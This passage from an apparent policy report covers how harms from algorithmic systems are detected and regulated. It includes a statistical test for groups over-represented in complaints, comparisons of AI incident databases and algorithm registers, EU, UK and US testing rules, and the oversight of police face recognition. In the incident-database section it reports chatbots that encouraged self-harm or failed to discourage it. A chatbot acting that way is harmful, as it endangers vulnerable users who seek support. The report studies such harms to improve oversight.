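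and asks whether the ratio exceeds a chosen factor, *β*. If no group files more than *b* times as many reports per harm as the average, a group that passes the test suffers harm at least *β* ÷ *b* times as often as the average user. Suppose women make up 40% of the people a hiring tool assesses and file 60% of the complaints, a ratio of 1.5. If women file at most 1.25 times as many complaints per harm as the average, their risk is at least 1.2 times the average.

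An administrator will want to look at the totals as reports arrive, so the test allows for constant checking. In its simplest version, the administrator flags a group once its count among the first *t* reports reaches

*tβs* + ½ × √(2.07 × *t* × ln[*k*(2 + log₂ *t*)² ÷ *α*])

where *s* is the group's share of users, *k* is the number of groups, and *α* is the accepted chance of ever flagging any group wrongly. The first term is the count to expect if the group were over-represented by exactly *β*, and the second is an allowance for luck. With two groups, a *β* of 1.25 and an *α* of 5%, the women in the example would reach the limit after about 440 reports. A single test on a date fixed in advance would need only about 100.

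A second version, which usually needs fewer reports, works like a series of bets. An imaginary gambler starts with $1 and repeatedly bets that the next report will come from the group, at odds that would be fair if the group were over-represented by exactly *β*. If the true ratio is no higher than *β*, the gambler is unlikely ever to build up a large sum. The administrator flags the group if the gambler's money reaches *k* ÷ *α* dollars.

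Both versions require the administrator to know each group's share of users. They treat reports as independent draws from a stable mix, although Dai and colleagues explain how to relax this. The value of *b* has to come from outside evidence or judgement, because the administrator can't tell from reports alone how readily each group complains.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on reports of myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle, after COVID-19 vaccination, taken from the US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). They used government vaccination figures for each group's share of users. They replayed the 2021 reports in order, using 29 groups defined by age and sex and a *β* of 2. The betting test flagged men aged 18 to 29 after 61 reports, on 23 March, and boys aged 12 to 17 after 241, on 8 May. Later studies confirmed that young men were the group most affected. The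 researchers had the advantage of already knowing which side effect to look for.

Their other trial used 2019 records from three large US mortgage lenders, with applicants divided into 115 groups by race, sex and age. The harm was being refused a loan despite a healthy debt-to-income ratio. The researchers had no complaints to work with, so they simulated them. When financially healthy applicants were most likely to complain, the betting test with a *β* of 1.2 needed an average of 638 reports to flag a first group, and the groups it flagged had suffered the harm 1.7 times as often as average. With a *β* of 1.8, it needed more than 16,000 reports. A faster test sometimes did badly. In one setting where the least financially healthy applicants complained most, the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 5% above normal.

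Pooling can't recover complaints that nobody makes, such as those of drivers who don't know that a pricing model overcharges them.

### Incident collections and the missing denominator

The best-known records of AI harm are collections of news stories. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) compares the two main ones, the AI Incident Database and a monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. Neither works like adverse-event reporting for medicines. At the time of the comparison, the database held 1,460 incidents and the monitor held 9,218, plus 5,312 "hazards" that could have led to incidents.

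| | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | VAERS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies reports | Volunteers, mostly sending in news articles | A news service, whose articles language models sort | Patients by choice, manufacturers and health workers by obligation |
| What an entry describes | An event, or a cluster of events | A group of articles | One person's reaction to a vaccine |
| Number of uses to divide by | None | None | Available from vaccination records |

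An unusual number of reports to VAERS gives officials a reason to investigate, although a report doesn't prove that the vaccine caused the illness. Counts of incidents drawn from news coverage are harder to interpret. The OECD monitor groups articles within a four-day window, so later coverage of the same event can be counted as a second incident. The AI Incident Database, by contrast, combines at least eight wrongful arrests in a single entry, *Incident 896*. The entry is dated to the day in January 2025 when The Washington Post published its investigation, although some of the arrests happened years earlier.

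Even with a perfect count of incidents, auditors would need the number of uses to calculate an incident rate. OECD's *Essex Police Suspends Live Facial Recognition Over Racial Bias* mentions at least one mistaken intervention but omits that the cameras had scanned about 2.6 million faces.

Without that number, a rising count can mislead. Mengesha and colleagues studied chatbots that encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, when Americans sought support. Entries for such failures in the AI Incident Database rose from two in 2024 to 12 in 2025. Working mainly from OpenAI's figures, the researchers estimated that the failures rose from about 2.4 million conversations to 4 million, while all conversations in which Americans sought such support rose from 4 million to 12 million. The share that went wrong therefore fell from 60% to about 33%. These estimates are rough. After allowing for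 uncertainty, the researchers estimated only a 59% probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell. Growth in known wrongful arrests could likewise reflect more face searches rather than worse ones.

Press coverage also determines which harms get counted. According to Mengesha and colleagues, a harm reaches a database only if someone notices it, recognises that AI was involved, records it and reports it, and the database then picks up the report. If half of all cases got through each of these five steps, only about 3% would reach the database. A fatal crash involving a driverless car is far more likely to get through than harm from a scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), which examined 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that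 anyone would report. Location also affects which harms get counted. In a third collection, AIAAIC, 46.9% of incidents were in the United States, according to *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025).

### Public registers of algorithms

A public register lists the systems that government bodies use, so that people can find out about a system before it appears in the news. Amsterdam and Helsinki published the first city registers in September 2020. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (Peljto, Heilmann and Cerrato, 2026) reports 69 active registers or similar collections worldwide by 2024. The UK has required central government departments to publish such records since 2024.

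Studies of these registers have found large gaps. A 2024 study by Nieuwenhuizen, which Peljto and colleagues review, found that more than half of Dutch municipalities had registered nothing and that only 5% of entries included an assessment of effects on fundamental rights. An earlier study by Cath and Jansen found that the Amsterdam and Helsinki registers covered mostly uncontroversial uses and left out welfare fraud detection and predictive policing. An EU database of high-risk systems will leave a similar gap for the public, because law enforcement entries go in a non-public section.

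A register's definition of AI can also exclude systems. The European Commission's guidelines give logistic regression, a standard statistical method for estimating the chance of an outcome, as an example of something that isn't AI. A register that followed them could omit a dropout warning system built that way, although a wrong label would affect a pupil just the same. The deployer usually fills in its own entry, and no independent party has to check it.

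One benefit Nieuwenhuizen found was that filling in the form made civil servants consider whether a system was justified, what its legal basis was and how they were managing its risks. Watchdogs found the published information of limited use. An entry would help them more if it stated how many decisions the system made each year, because they could then calculate its rate of known errors.

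## What the law requires to be tested, and where it requires nothing

Essex Police commissioned tests of its cameras, and the University of Maryland ran a trial of its study assistant, but no law specified what they should measure or what result would be good enough. The table shows which of the six parts of an evaluation regime exist for each use as of December 2026. The "agreed measure" column includes any official standard or rule that defines how to measure errors, selection or prices, and the other columns include only what a law or government rule provides for. "In part" means a rule covers only some systems, places or harms. "Planned" means a government has adopted or announced a rule that doesn't apply yet.

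| Use | Where | Agreed measure | Test before use | Independent tester | Published results | Monitoring in use | Power to stop use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biometric identification | EU | Exists | Planned | Planned | Absent | Planned | In part |
| | UK | Exists | In part | Planned | Absent | In part | In part |
| | US | Exists | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Hiring | EU | Absent | Planned | Absent | Planned | Planned | In part |
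| | UK | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | In part |
| | US | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Education | EU | Absent | Planned | Absent | Planned | Planned | In part |
| | UK | Absent | In part | Absent | Absent | In part | In part |
| | US | Absent | In part | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent |
| Insurance | EU | Absent | Planned | Absent | Planned | Planned | In part |
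| | UK | Absent | Absent | Absent | Absent | In part | In part |
| | US | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part | In part |
| Other policing | EU | Absent | Planned | Absent | Absent | Planned | In part |
| | UK | Absent | In part | Absent | Absent | In part | In part |
| | US | Absent | In part | Absent | Absent | In part | In part |

Biometric identification is the only use with an agreed way of counting errors in all three places, because a laboratory can know the right answer in advance. The measures that exist for other uses don't identify who was wrongly judged. New York City's Local Law 144 requires audits of hiring tools to compare selection rates, but these don't show how many capable applicants a tool rejected. Most American states make car insurers justify their prices by expected claims, which doesn't establish whether a credit score is a proxy for race.

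Governments almost never require anyone to show, before use, that a system improves outcomes. The clearest exceptions are American and narrow. Schools must spend federal school-improvement money on programmes that at least one well-designed study has linked to better results, though the study needn't be a randomised trial. Under a White House memorandum of April 2025, federal agencies must test "high-impact" AI before using it, document the benefit they expect, monitor it, and stop using systems that don't comply. The memorandum doesn't apply to local police, and agency officials can waive its requirements.

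The last column gives too favourable a picture, because data protection regulators in the EU and the UK can order an organisation to stop using personal data unlawfully, but a system can be useless without breaking any data protection rule.

### What the EU counts as high-risk

Most of the testing duties in the EU's 2024 AI Act apply only to "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including some in education, hiring, policing, insurance and biometric identification.

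| Use | On the list | Missing or doubtful |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Targeting job adverts, filtering applications, evaluating candidates | |
| Education | Admissions, marking, choosing a pupil's level of education, detecting cheating in tests | Tutors that don't assess pupils, detectors run on coursework, dropout warnings |
| Insurance | Pricing and risk assessment in life and health insurance | Car and home insurance, private insurers' decisions on claims |
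| Policing | Scoring a person's risk of offending or becoming a victim, judging the reliability of evidence | Maps that score places, gunshot detectors |
| Biometric identification | Identifying people at a distance, live or from recordings | One-to-one checks that confirm an identity |

A vendor can decide that a product on the list isn't high-risk, for example because it only prepares material for a person's decision. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people, so most résumé scorers shouldn't qualify. The vendor has to write down its reasons and register the product. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, shortened the registration entry, but authorities can still request the reasons.

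### What vendors must test, and who checks

The vendor of a high-risk system must assess its risks, examine its training data for bias, and document how it was built and tested. The system must keep logs automatically and allow human oversight. Its instructions must include its accuracy and, where appropriate, how well it works for particular groups. The instructions for hiring, education and insurance systems will go in a public EU database, but police systems are exempt from this requirement.

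The vendor also has to test the product before selling it, against measures and thresholds set in advance. But the vendor chooses them, and they only have to suit the product's purpose. The maker of an essay detector could choose overall accuracy, which can hide many false accusations, and an inspector who objected would have to argue that the measure was unsuitable. The Act does not require the vendor to show that using the product improves anything.

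Under the European Union's AI Act, vendors of hiring, education, insurance and most police systems decide for themselves whether they have met the requirements. Only biometric systems may need a check by an outside body, and even their vendors can assess themselves if they have followed official technical standards that cover all the requirements. Those standards don't exist yet, so an outside body would currently have to check every biometric product. For products that police will use, that body is a public supervisory authority.

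### What deployers must do

Deployers have lighter duties. They must follow the system's instructions for use, put trained staff in charge of oversight, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them. If they have reason to think it poses a serious risk, they must suspend it and inform the vendor and the authorities. At least two people must separately confirm a biometric match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt the police.

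Public bodies, private providers of public services, and life and health insurers must also assess the system's likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment describes who could be harmed, how, and what the deployer will do about it, but it doesn't have to include any measured error rates. Ordinary private employers don't have to write an assessment.

The 2026 amendments now allow deployers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity to look for discrimination, if no other data would do and they delete it afterwards. This could reduce the kind of missing data that made many of New York's hiring audits unreliable, but the amendment explicitly does not require deployers to look for discrimination.

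### Later dates and missing standards

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but now apply from 2 December 2027 for everything in Annex III. A system already on the market by then is exempt until its design changes significantly, and the exemption covers new copies as well as those already sold. A vendor that sells its first copy of a résumé screener in November 2027 could therefore keep selling it unchanged for years. Systems intended for public authorities, including police forces and state schools, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. Most vendors update their products often, so the exemption may not last long, but it gives them a reason to put off a major redesign, even one that would reduce errors.

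The official reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European Commission requested them in 2023 and that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. One standard, published in October 2026, covers how a vendor organises its quality management, so it doesn't specify which errors the maker of a hiring tool should count. The others are still in development.

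Lawyers disagree about how much the amendments changed. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes more cosmetic than real and argues that they mainly gave the EU more time. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, so she wanted the substance to change as well as the date. The National Law Review warns companies against treating the delay as a general pause. But the Act's testing requirements don't yet protect people applying for jobs in 2026 or 2027.

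### Colorado's retreat from impact assessments

Colorado passed the first broad American law on high-risk AI in 2024 and replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework*, the new law drops the old one's requirements that companies take reasonable care and carry out annual impact assessments.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) requires disclosure and human review instead of testing. From 1 January 2027, a deployer must tell people that it uses an automated system in decisions about jobs, education and several other services. After an unfavourable decision, the deployer has 30 days to explain the system's role. The person can then correct wrong data and ask for a human review, which the deployer must provide "to the extent commercially reasonable". Vendors must disclose known limitations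 and announce significant updates, but the law doesn't require anyone to look for unknown limitations.

The reviewer must not "default to the system output". A deployer could plant errors in the output to check whether reviewers catch them, but the law doesn't require this test. The law also doesn't cover police decisions, exempts "classroom personalization", and counts insurers as compliant if they are subject to the state's separate insurance rules.

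Only the attorney general can enforce the new law, so individuals can't sue under it. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for the first year, assuming the work would need 0.4 of an extra employee. In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, EPIC objects that many of the organisations most likely to use these systems are exempt. The law may still encourage some testing, because it lets courts in discrimination cases divide the blame between vendor and deployer, and it voids contract terms that shift one party's liability to the other.

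Businesses, by contrast, have asked for more time. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce in October, Crenshaw (2026) said that the detailed rules were still in draft and requested a year to comply once they were final. The attorney general's office had offered only to focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) noted in May that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could also delay the law's start.

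### California and Illinois

The California privacy regulator's rules on automated decisions take effect on the same day as Colorado's law. They apply only to larger businesses and those that deal heavily in personal data, and only where a system makes a significant decision without real human involvement. Zweifel-Keegan (2026) explains in *A view from DC* that these businesses must let people opt out or appeal to a human. A business is exempt from this requirement for a hiring or admissions tool that only assesses ability to perform, if the tool "works for that purpose" without unlawful discrimination.

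That condition comes closer than most laws to requiring proof that a hiring tool predicts performance. But an employer has to meet it only to qualify for an exemption, and the rule doesn't specify a validity study or any other test. An employer can also stay outside the rules by having someone who understands the output review each case and make the decision. The same package includes risk assessments, in which a business weighs a system's benefits against its risks to privacy (California Privacy Protection Agency, *Final Statement of Reasons and Updated Informative Digest*).

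California employment rules, in force since October 2025, make bias testing useful in court without requiring it. When an applicant sues, the court can consider whether the employer tested, how good and recent the test was, and what the employer did about the results. Employers must also keep the hiring system's data for four years, so a claimant's expert may be able to calculate selection rates that the employer never calculated.

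Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect and from using postcodes as a proxy for a protected group. Employers must disclose their use of AI, but the law doesn't require them to measure its effect. An older Illinois law requires employers to report the race and ethnicity of applicants who were and weren't selected for an in-person interview, but only if AI analysis of a video interview alone decides who is selected. The requirement doesn't apply if a recruiter also looks at the results, even briefly.

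### Federal policy on unintended discrimination

Meanwhile, the federal government is removing one of the main reasons to measure selection rates. In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to give the lowest priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, meaning unintended unequal effects. The Justice Department's later opinion against the federal hiring guidelines follows the same policy. In December 2025 the department also repealed its disparate-impact rules for its grant recipients, which include many police forces.

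In 1991 Congress wrote disparate-impact liability in employment into law, so applicants can still sue unless Congress or the Supreme Court changes that. But they will get less help from federal agencies, which can demand records that applicants never see. State laws such as those in Illinois and California still apply, though the administration is trying to override state rules on AI.

### State rules that set a test for police

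American state laws on police face recognition contain some of the most specific testing requirements anywhere. Virginia lets local police use only software that NIST has evaluated and that found at least 98% of the people it should have found in a relevant set of pictures, with minimal differences between demographic groups. Washington State requires agencies to test the software in working conditions before using it for important decisions, and requires vendors to let independent testers measure its accuracy for different groups.

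Virginia's pass mark is weaker than it sounds because it sets a minimum for true positives but no maximum for false positives, so an algorithm could pass with a low enough threshold. The test also uses NIST's pictures, so a police force could take an algorithm that passed and search with blurred stills at a different setting. Washington's requirement is better on this point because it covers the conditions in which the agency will work.

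| American rule | Status in December 2026 | What someone must measure |
|---|---|---|
| Colorado's general AI law | Starts January 2027 | Nothing |
| California's privacy rules | Start January 2027 | No set measure |
| California's employment rules | In force | Nothing, but tests count in court |
| Illinois's ban on discriminatory AI in employment | In force | Nothing |
| Illinois's video interview law | In force | Race and ethnicity of those selected and rejected, if AI alone decides |
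| Virginia's police law | In force | True positives and differences between groups |
| Washington State's face recognition law | In force | Performance in working conditions |
| White House memorandum | In force for federal agencies | Performance before and during use, and expected benefit |

### Britain's equality duty

Britain has no general AI law, but the Equality Act 2010 obliges public bodies to consider how their decisions affect different groups, and this duty can amount to a requirement to test. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had broken the duty by using live face recognition without trying to find out, either directly or through independent checks, whether the software was biased by race or sex. The claimant, Ed Bridges, didn't have to prove that it was.

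The ruling helps to explain why British police forces now commission tests of their cameras. The duty also covers state schools, and it continues to apply once a system is in use. But it concerns only equality, so a force could satisfy it with software that treats everyone equally but doesn't reduce crime. The court also didn't say how large a test should be or what gap between groups is acceptable, which left Essex Police to weigh two conflicting studies on its own.

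The Equality Act forbids private employers and insurers to discriminate, including indirectly, but they don't have to check whether they are discriminating. The Financial Conduct Authority does, however, expect insurers to monitor whether some groups of customers get worse results than others.

### Banning a use instead of testing it

Some critics think that testing is the wrong response to certain uses because it makes them look respectable. In *A Mulching Proposal* (2019), a satire, Keyes, Hutson and Durbin imagine an algorithm that picks out elderly people to be turned into food. They make it fairer, more transparent and more accountable, but it remains monstrous. Their point is that a test measures how well a system does a task and can't show whether anyone should do it. A good result can even give officials a reason to expand the system.

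Live face recognition is the most serious real example. Essex Police scanned about 7,400 faces for every correct alert. A more accurate camera would lead officers to stop fewer innocent people, but it would also be better at tracking everyone else, so it would not help people who object to the scanning itself.

The usual reply to calls for a ban is that police and companies will go on using untested systems while others argue about it. Even if a ban passes, police may get around it. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that police in San Francisco and Austin, which had banned most police use of face recognition, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. Testing can also stop a harmful use, at least for a while, as it did in Essex.

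Test results can answer an objection only if a perfect result would remove it. Most people who criticise hiring software would presumably accept a tool that chose capable people and treated groups fairly, so evidence could change their minds. Another accuracy study would not address the concerns of someone who objects on principle to police identifying passers-by.

The EU has used both kinds of reason. Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned several practices in the five uses:

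- software that infers emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons
- predictions that a person will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality traits
- face databases built by indiscriminately collecting pictures from the internet or security cameras
- systems that use biometric data to deduce a person's race, religion, politics or sexual orientation
- live face recognition by police in public places, with exceptions

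The Act's preamble justifies the ban on reading emotions partly on the grounds that the scientific evidence that it works is weak, because people express the same emotion differently across cultures and situations. Better evidence could in principle undermine that argument. For live face recognition, the preamble relies more on the feeling of constant surveillance and the risk that people will stay away from protests.

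The exceptions for live face recognition are fairly wide. If national law allows it, police may use it to look for missing people and victims of certain crimes, to prevent a terrorist attack or another imminent threat to life, and to find suspects in serious crimes. They need approval from a court or an independent authority, though in an emergency they can start first and apply within 24 hours. Checking registered sex offenders at a carnival, as London police did in 2026, doesn't appear among the permitted purposes. Searching recorded footage isn't banned, but it counts as high-risk, so the testing requirements that now start in December 2027 will apply to it.

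## Public laboratories, regulators, inspectors and state auditors

A law that requires a test achieves little unless somebody runs the test well, sees the result and can act on it. Each public body usually does only part of this work. Measurement laboratories such as NPL and NIST test products. Regulators such as the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforce particular laws. Inspectorates visit organisations and watch how staff work, and state auditors check whether public bodies spend money sensibly and do their jobs.

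| | Getting data | Running technical tests | Independence from the user | Stopping a use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Has its own test material, but needs permission to use an organisation's records | Its main job | Separate, but often works for the organisation that buys or uses the product | Can't |
| Regulator | Can demand documents and carry out compulsory audits | Often has few testers | Strong | Can, if the use breaks the law it enforces |
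| Inspectorate | Sees records, interviews staff and watches them work | Rarely | Separate, but also expected to make the service more efficient | Can only recommend |
| State auditor | Sees the records of the public bodies it audits | Sometimes | Strong, and can audit regulators too | Can only recommend |

### How the regulator missed a known bias

Police chiefs had known since September 2024 that the software searching the Police National Database was biased. The ICO found out in late November 2025. In the ICO's *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), deputy commissioner Emily Keaney said it was "disappointing that we had not previously been told", despite her office's regular contact with the Home Office and police bodies.

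The testing had worked, but the results went to the government and the police, and nobody passed them to the ICO. The ICO can legally demand specific documents, but this power is most useful when it knows what to ask for. It could also have routinely asked every police force for all its test results. A simpler solution would be to require anyone who tests police software to send the results to the regulator.

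### What a data protection audit measures

The ICO published its first audit of police face recognition three months before it heard about the bias. The *South Wales Police and Gwent Police Data protection audit report* (2025) gave both forces the top rating, "high" assurance, for retrospective searches, and gave South Wales the same rating for live cameras. The published summary doesn't mention the national database, so the auditors may have looked only at other software.

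The forces had volunteered for the audit, and Computer Weekly's *ICO publishes summary of police facial recognition audit* notes that they agreed its scope with the ICO beforehand. The auditors read policies, interviewed staff, inspected a selection of records and watched demonstrations of the technology. They checked, for example, whether South Wales could show that it had obtained its watchlist pictures lawfully, and whether the forces reviewed each retrospective search afterwards. The auditors made 17 recommendations, and the main ones were about how long the forces keep data and whether their documents were up to date.

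This kind of audit can reveal that a force has no proper record of where its pictures came from, or has never asked whether its software is accurate. It doesn't measure how accurate the software is, whether the cameras reduce crime or how many innocent people officers stop. A demonstration shows that the software can find a face, but NPL needed more than 7,400 searches to measure how often the Cognitec product was wrong. A force with excellent paperwork and poor software could do well in the audit. The ICO (2025) called the audit a "snapshot in time" and not a green light for all forces.

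By August 2026 the ICO had audited five forces and made 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part, according to Winson in *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. Its audit of the Metropolitan Police in November produced another 29, compared with an average of 21 for the first five forces. The higher count doesn't show that the Met is worse, because the ICO tailors each audit to the force and a recommendation may be about anything from a missing version number to an unchecked algorithm. The ICO also warns against comparing the reports.

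Among other improvements, the ICO wanted forces to do better at checking that systems are accurate and reducing the risk of bias, so at least some weren't doing this well enough. The audits cover only a minority of the forces using live cameras. Wilding and Booth counted at least 13 that had used them by March 2026, and Keaney wrote in August that more were starting to do so with no experience of using them in public, Infosecurity Magazine reported.

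### A regulator with powers but few testers

The ICO can do more than make recommendations. Its *Information Commissioner's response to Home Office Consultation on a new legal framework* (2026) lists its powers, which include compulsory audits, fines, and enforcement notices that can require an organisation to stop processing data. Muncaster (2026), in *ICO Reprimands Met Over Third-Party Data Leak*, reports that in October the ICO gave the Metropolitan Police a reprimand and an enforcement notice over privacy failings linked to Auror, a platform for sharing reports of shop crime.

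The ICO also has fairly broad legal grounds for acting on a bad test result. In its response, it explains that police use of face recognition must be strictly necessary, which depends partly on whether the technology achieves its aim. Police must also have taken appropriate steps to find and eliminate bias. In principle, then, the ICO could object to cameras that don't work, or to a force that had never tested them.

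Measuring these things is harder for the ICO. The same response concedes that data protection "is not well placed to address technical standards in isolation". *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026), also from the ICO, says that forces should routinely test for bias themselves, including bias from who is on the watchlist. Essex Police had done roughly that before the ICO's auditors arrived, and the ICO's contribution was to make the resulting pause public. That was valuable because other forces could then check their own settings, but the ICO wouldn't have known about the disparity without somebody else's test.

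This may improve. The ICO said in February that it would soon be able to compel witnesses to attend interviews and to commission technical reports. If it used the second power to order a laboratory test of a product under the conditions in which a police force uses it, the ICO would have both the evidence and the power to act on it.

### Inspectors and daily practice

HMICFRS, the police inspectorate, examined what officers did and found that some British investigators didn't know a face match was only a lead. Neither a laboratory test nor a review of policies would have revealed this. Inspectors can also compare organisations that have the same product and the same written rules. William Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, who advises on police use of biometrics and cameras, made a similar comparison. He writes in *Commissioner's statement on facial recognition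 consultation response* (2026) that he had watched several live deployments and seen differences in practice between forces.

Inspectors can't calculate error rates from such observations unless they also take a random sample of cases and work out the right answers. An inspectorate may also have other aims. A year before it reported on the safeguards, HMICFRS had urged forces to make more use of face recognition. An inspector can consistently want a useful tool used both more often and more carefully, but a body that has publicly encouraged a technology may find it harder to recommend stopping it.

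### State auditors

State auditors can report when an overseer does its job badly. The New York State Comptroller, for example, reviewed New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 and found potential violations that the city had missed. The office has also examined how the city governs its own use of AI.

Its first audit, published in 2023, looked at agencies including the police and education departments and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". It recommended that the city adopt a single AI framework, identify gaps in policy and put effective rules in place. A follow-up published on 27 August 2026 found that the city's Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations.

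Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City had written definitions of AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI, set up a steering committee and begun a process for assessing risks. But it still had no complete list of the AI tools its agencies used and no formal way for the public to raise concerns. Agencies reported their own tools, and some risk assessments were voluntary. Smart Cities Dive adds that the city hadn't finished its rules for approving tools or for monitoring their accuracy and bias. A city spokesperson replied that the annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. The longer list is progress, but because agencies decide what to report, the number of missing tools is unknown.

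The problem extends beyond the city. Government Technology reports that the Comptroller audited four state agencies, including those for prisons and motor vehicles, and found central oversight of their AI "inadequate".

City councillors have since required the city to set up an Office of Algorithmic Accountability by June 2026 to analyse agencies' tools, evaluate their risks and take complaints. City Hall said in the summer that the budget included six posts for the office, but it had announced nothing about the office's work. Six people couldn't test every tool used by the police, the schools and dozens of other agencies, so they would have to choose a few or rely on the agencies' own tests.

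The Comptroller's audit of AI governance, like the ICO's audits, mainly examined rules and responsibilities. Auditors can also examine results, as the audits of gunshot detectors in Chicago and New York did by comparing alerts with what police found at the scene. The New York City Comptroller, whose office is separate from the state's, examined MyCity, an online portal that had cost $100 million, in the *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation*. Without needing a laboratory, the auditors tested the portal's chatbot with questions to which they knew the answers. It appeared unable to give accurate or consistent information.

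#### Nine Dutch algorithms

National audit offices can examine algorithms across a whole government. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit chose nine algorithms, both simple and complex, that affected people or businesses, and checked each against requirements it had published earlier. These covered who was responsible for the algorithm, the quality of the model and its data, privacy, and basic computer security such as access controls. Ethical questions were part of all four areas.

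Three of the nine audited systems met all the basic requirements. The other six included the Crime Anticipation System, which Dutch police used to predict where and when crimes such as burglary were likely. The auditors found that the police hadn't checked it for bias. The police therefore had no evidence of whether its predictions were biased, even though the system could have been sending patrols back to the same neighbourhoods.

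Unlike a single investigation, the Dutch method applies the same questions to a tax office and a police force, so a parliament can see which agencies are behind. However, an agency can pass by showing that it carries out checks, and the court would need far more time to repeat those checks itself for every algorithm in government.

### The watchdog that Britain plans

On 4 November 2026 the British government announced a plan to bring several of these functions together for police face recognition and similar technologies. An independent body would take over and expand the work of existing overseers. The consultation had proposed merging Webster's post with that of the Forensic Science Regulator, who sets quality standards for forensic evidence. Under the Home Office plan:

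- Technologies used by law enforcement would need rigorous, independent tests for bias by age, gender and race.
- A specific law would require the use of face recognition to be proportionate and based on intelligence. Police could use it only where they believed wanted people might be present.
- The government would write a statutory code of practice for police in consultation with the new body, and a separate code for businesses such as shops.
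- In extreme cases, the watchdog could seek a court injunction to stop a force from using a technology.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics* (2026) says the rules will cover other public bodies as well as police. None of this is law yet, and Webster expects the details in a Police Reform Bill. The government is already spending £11 million to triple the number of camera vans.

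The plan would fill some of the largest gaps in British oversight. With a required independent test, no force could rely on a vendor's claims as Essex Police did at first. But the announcement covers tests for bias, not tests of how many wanted people the cameras miss or whether they reduce crime. It also doesn't commit anyone to publishing the results or repeating the tests after an update.

The result of a bias test depends heavily on how the testers define bias. The Home Office says its new software for retrospective searches has been proven to be "without bias", but the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) tested it on sharp pictures. The code would have to require tests on blurred stills as well.

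The watchdog's power to stop a use is also limited, because it would have to persuade a court, whereas the ICO can already issue an enforcement notice without asking a judge. An injunction would still be useful against a police force whose cameras broke the new rules without breaking data protection law.

#### Questions about powers, standards and resources

Webster welcomed the plan but asked which powers Parliament would write into law and which would appear only in the code. The difference matters because, as the ICO pointed out in its response, regulators usually can't enforce a code directly. They have to show that an organisation broke the law behind it. Webster also asked who would decide whether a particular technology works, how national technical standards would emerge, and how anyone would make businesses comply.

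His last question was whether the new body would have enough money and expertise, which will probably determine how useful it is. If it has its own testers, or a budget to commission tests from NPL, it can challenge a force's figures. Otherwise it will mostly read documents written by forces and vendors, as the ICO's auditors do now.

The two existing overseers disagree about whether a single body should handle all the oversight. Webster thinks it would tidy up a "cluttered regulatory landscape". The ICO doesn't object to merging the two smaller posts, but it opposed giving every oversight function to one body, because data protection law would still apply and two regulators might give a police force contradictory orders. It wants a legal right to be consulted and written agreements about who does what. The ICO has an interest in keeping its own role, but its worry is reasonable. The missed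 warning about the police database suggests that any agreement should also cover the sharing of test results.

### Hiring, insurance and schools

The ICO was cautious about applying the police model to other organisations and said this would need more analysis, consultation and parliamentary debate. Part of the difficulty is practical, because no watchdog could visit more than a tiny fraction of the hundreds of thousands of private employers. England and Wales have only 43 local police forces, all of them public and many using the same few products.

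In hiring, it would be more efficient to inspect vendors first, because a single inspection could cover many decisions. In the pymetrics study, one vendor's games assessed applicants for 156 employers. The ICO's audits of companies that make AI recruitment tools, reported in November 2024, led to almost 300 recommendations. Some tools let recruiters filter out people with protected characteristics, and some guessed applicants' gender or ethnicity from their names. A public laboratory could add matched-pair tests of the finished products. To check whether the scores predict job performance, a regulator would have to obtain and link vendors' scores and employers' performance records. Employers' own thresholds would still need separate checks.

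Of the five fields, insurance has the least need for a new watchdog, because supervisors already have access to claims. The Financial Conduct Authority's study of 6.1 million car policies shows that a regulator can measure price gaps on a scale no outsider could match. American state supervisors have a questionnaire about insurers' AI, but it doesn't prescribe a test. They could require an independent test, as the British plan does, and examine a random sample of real decisions, as the inspector general did when reviewing Medicare refusals.

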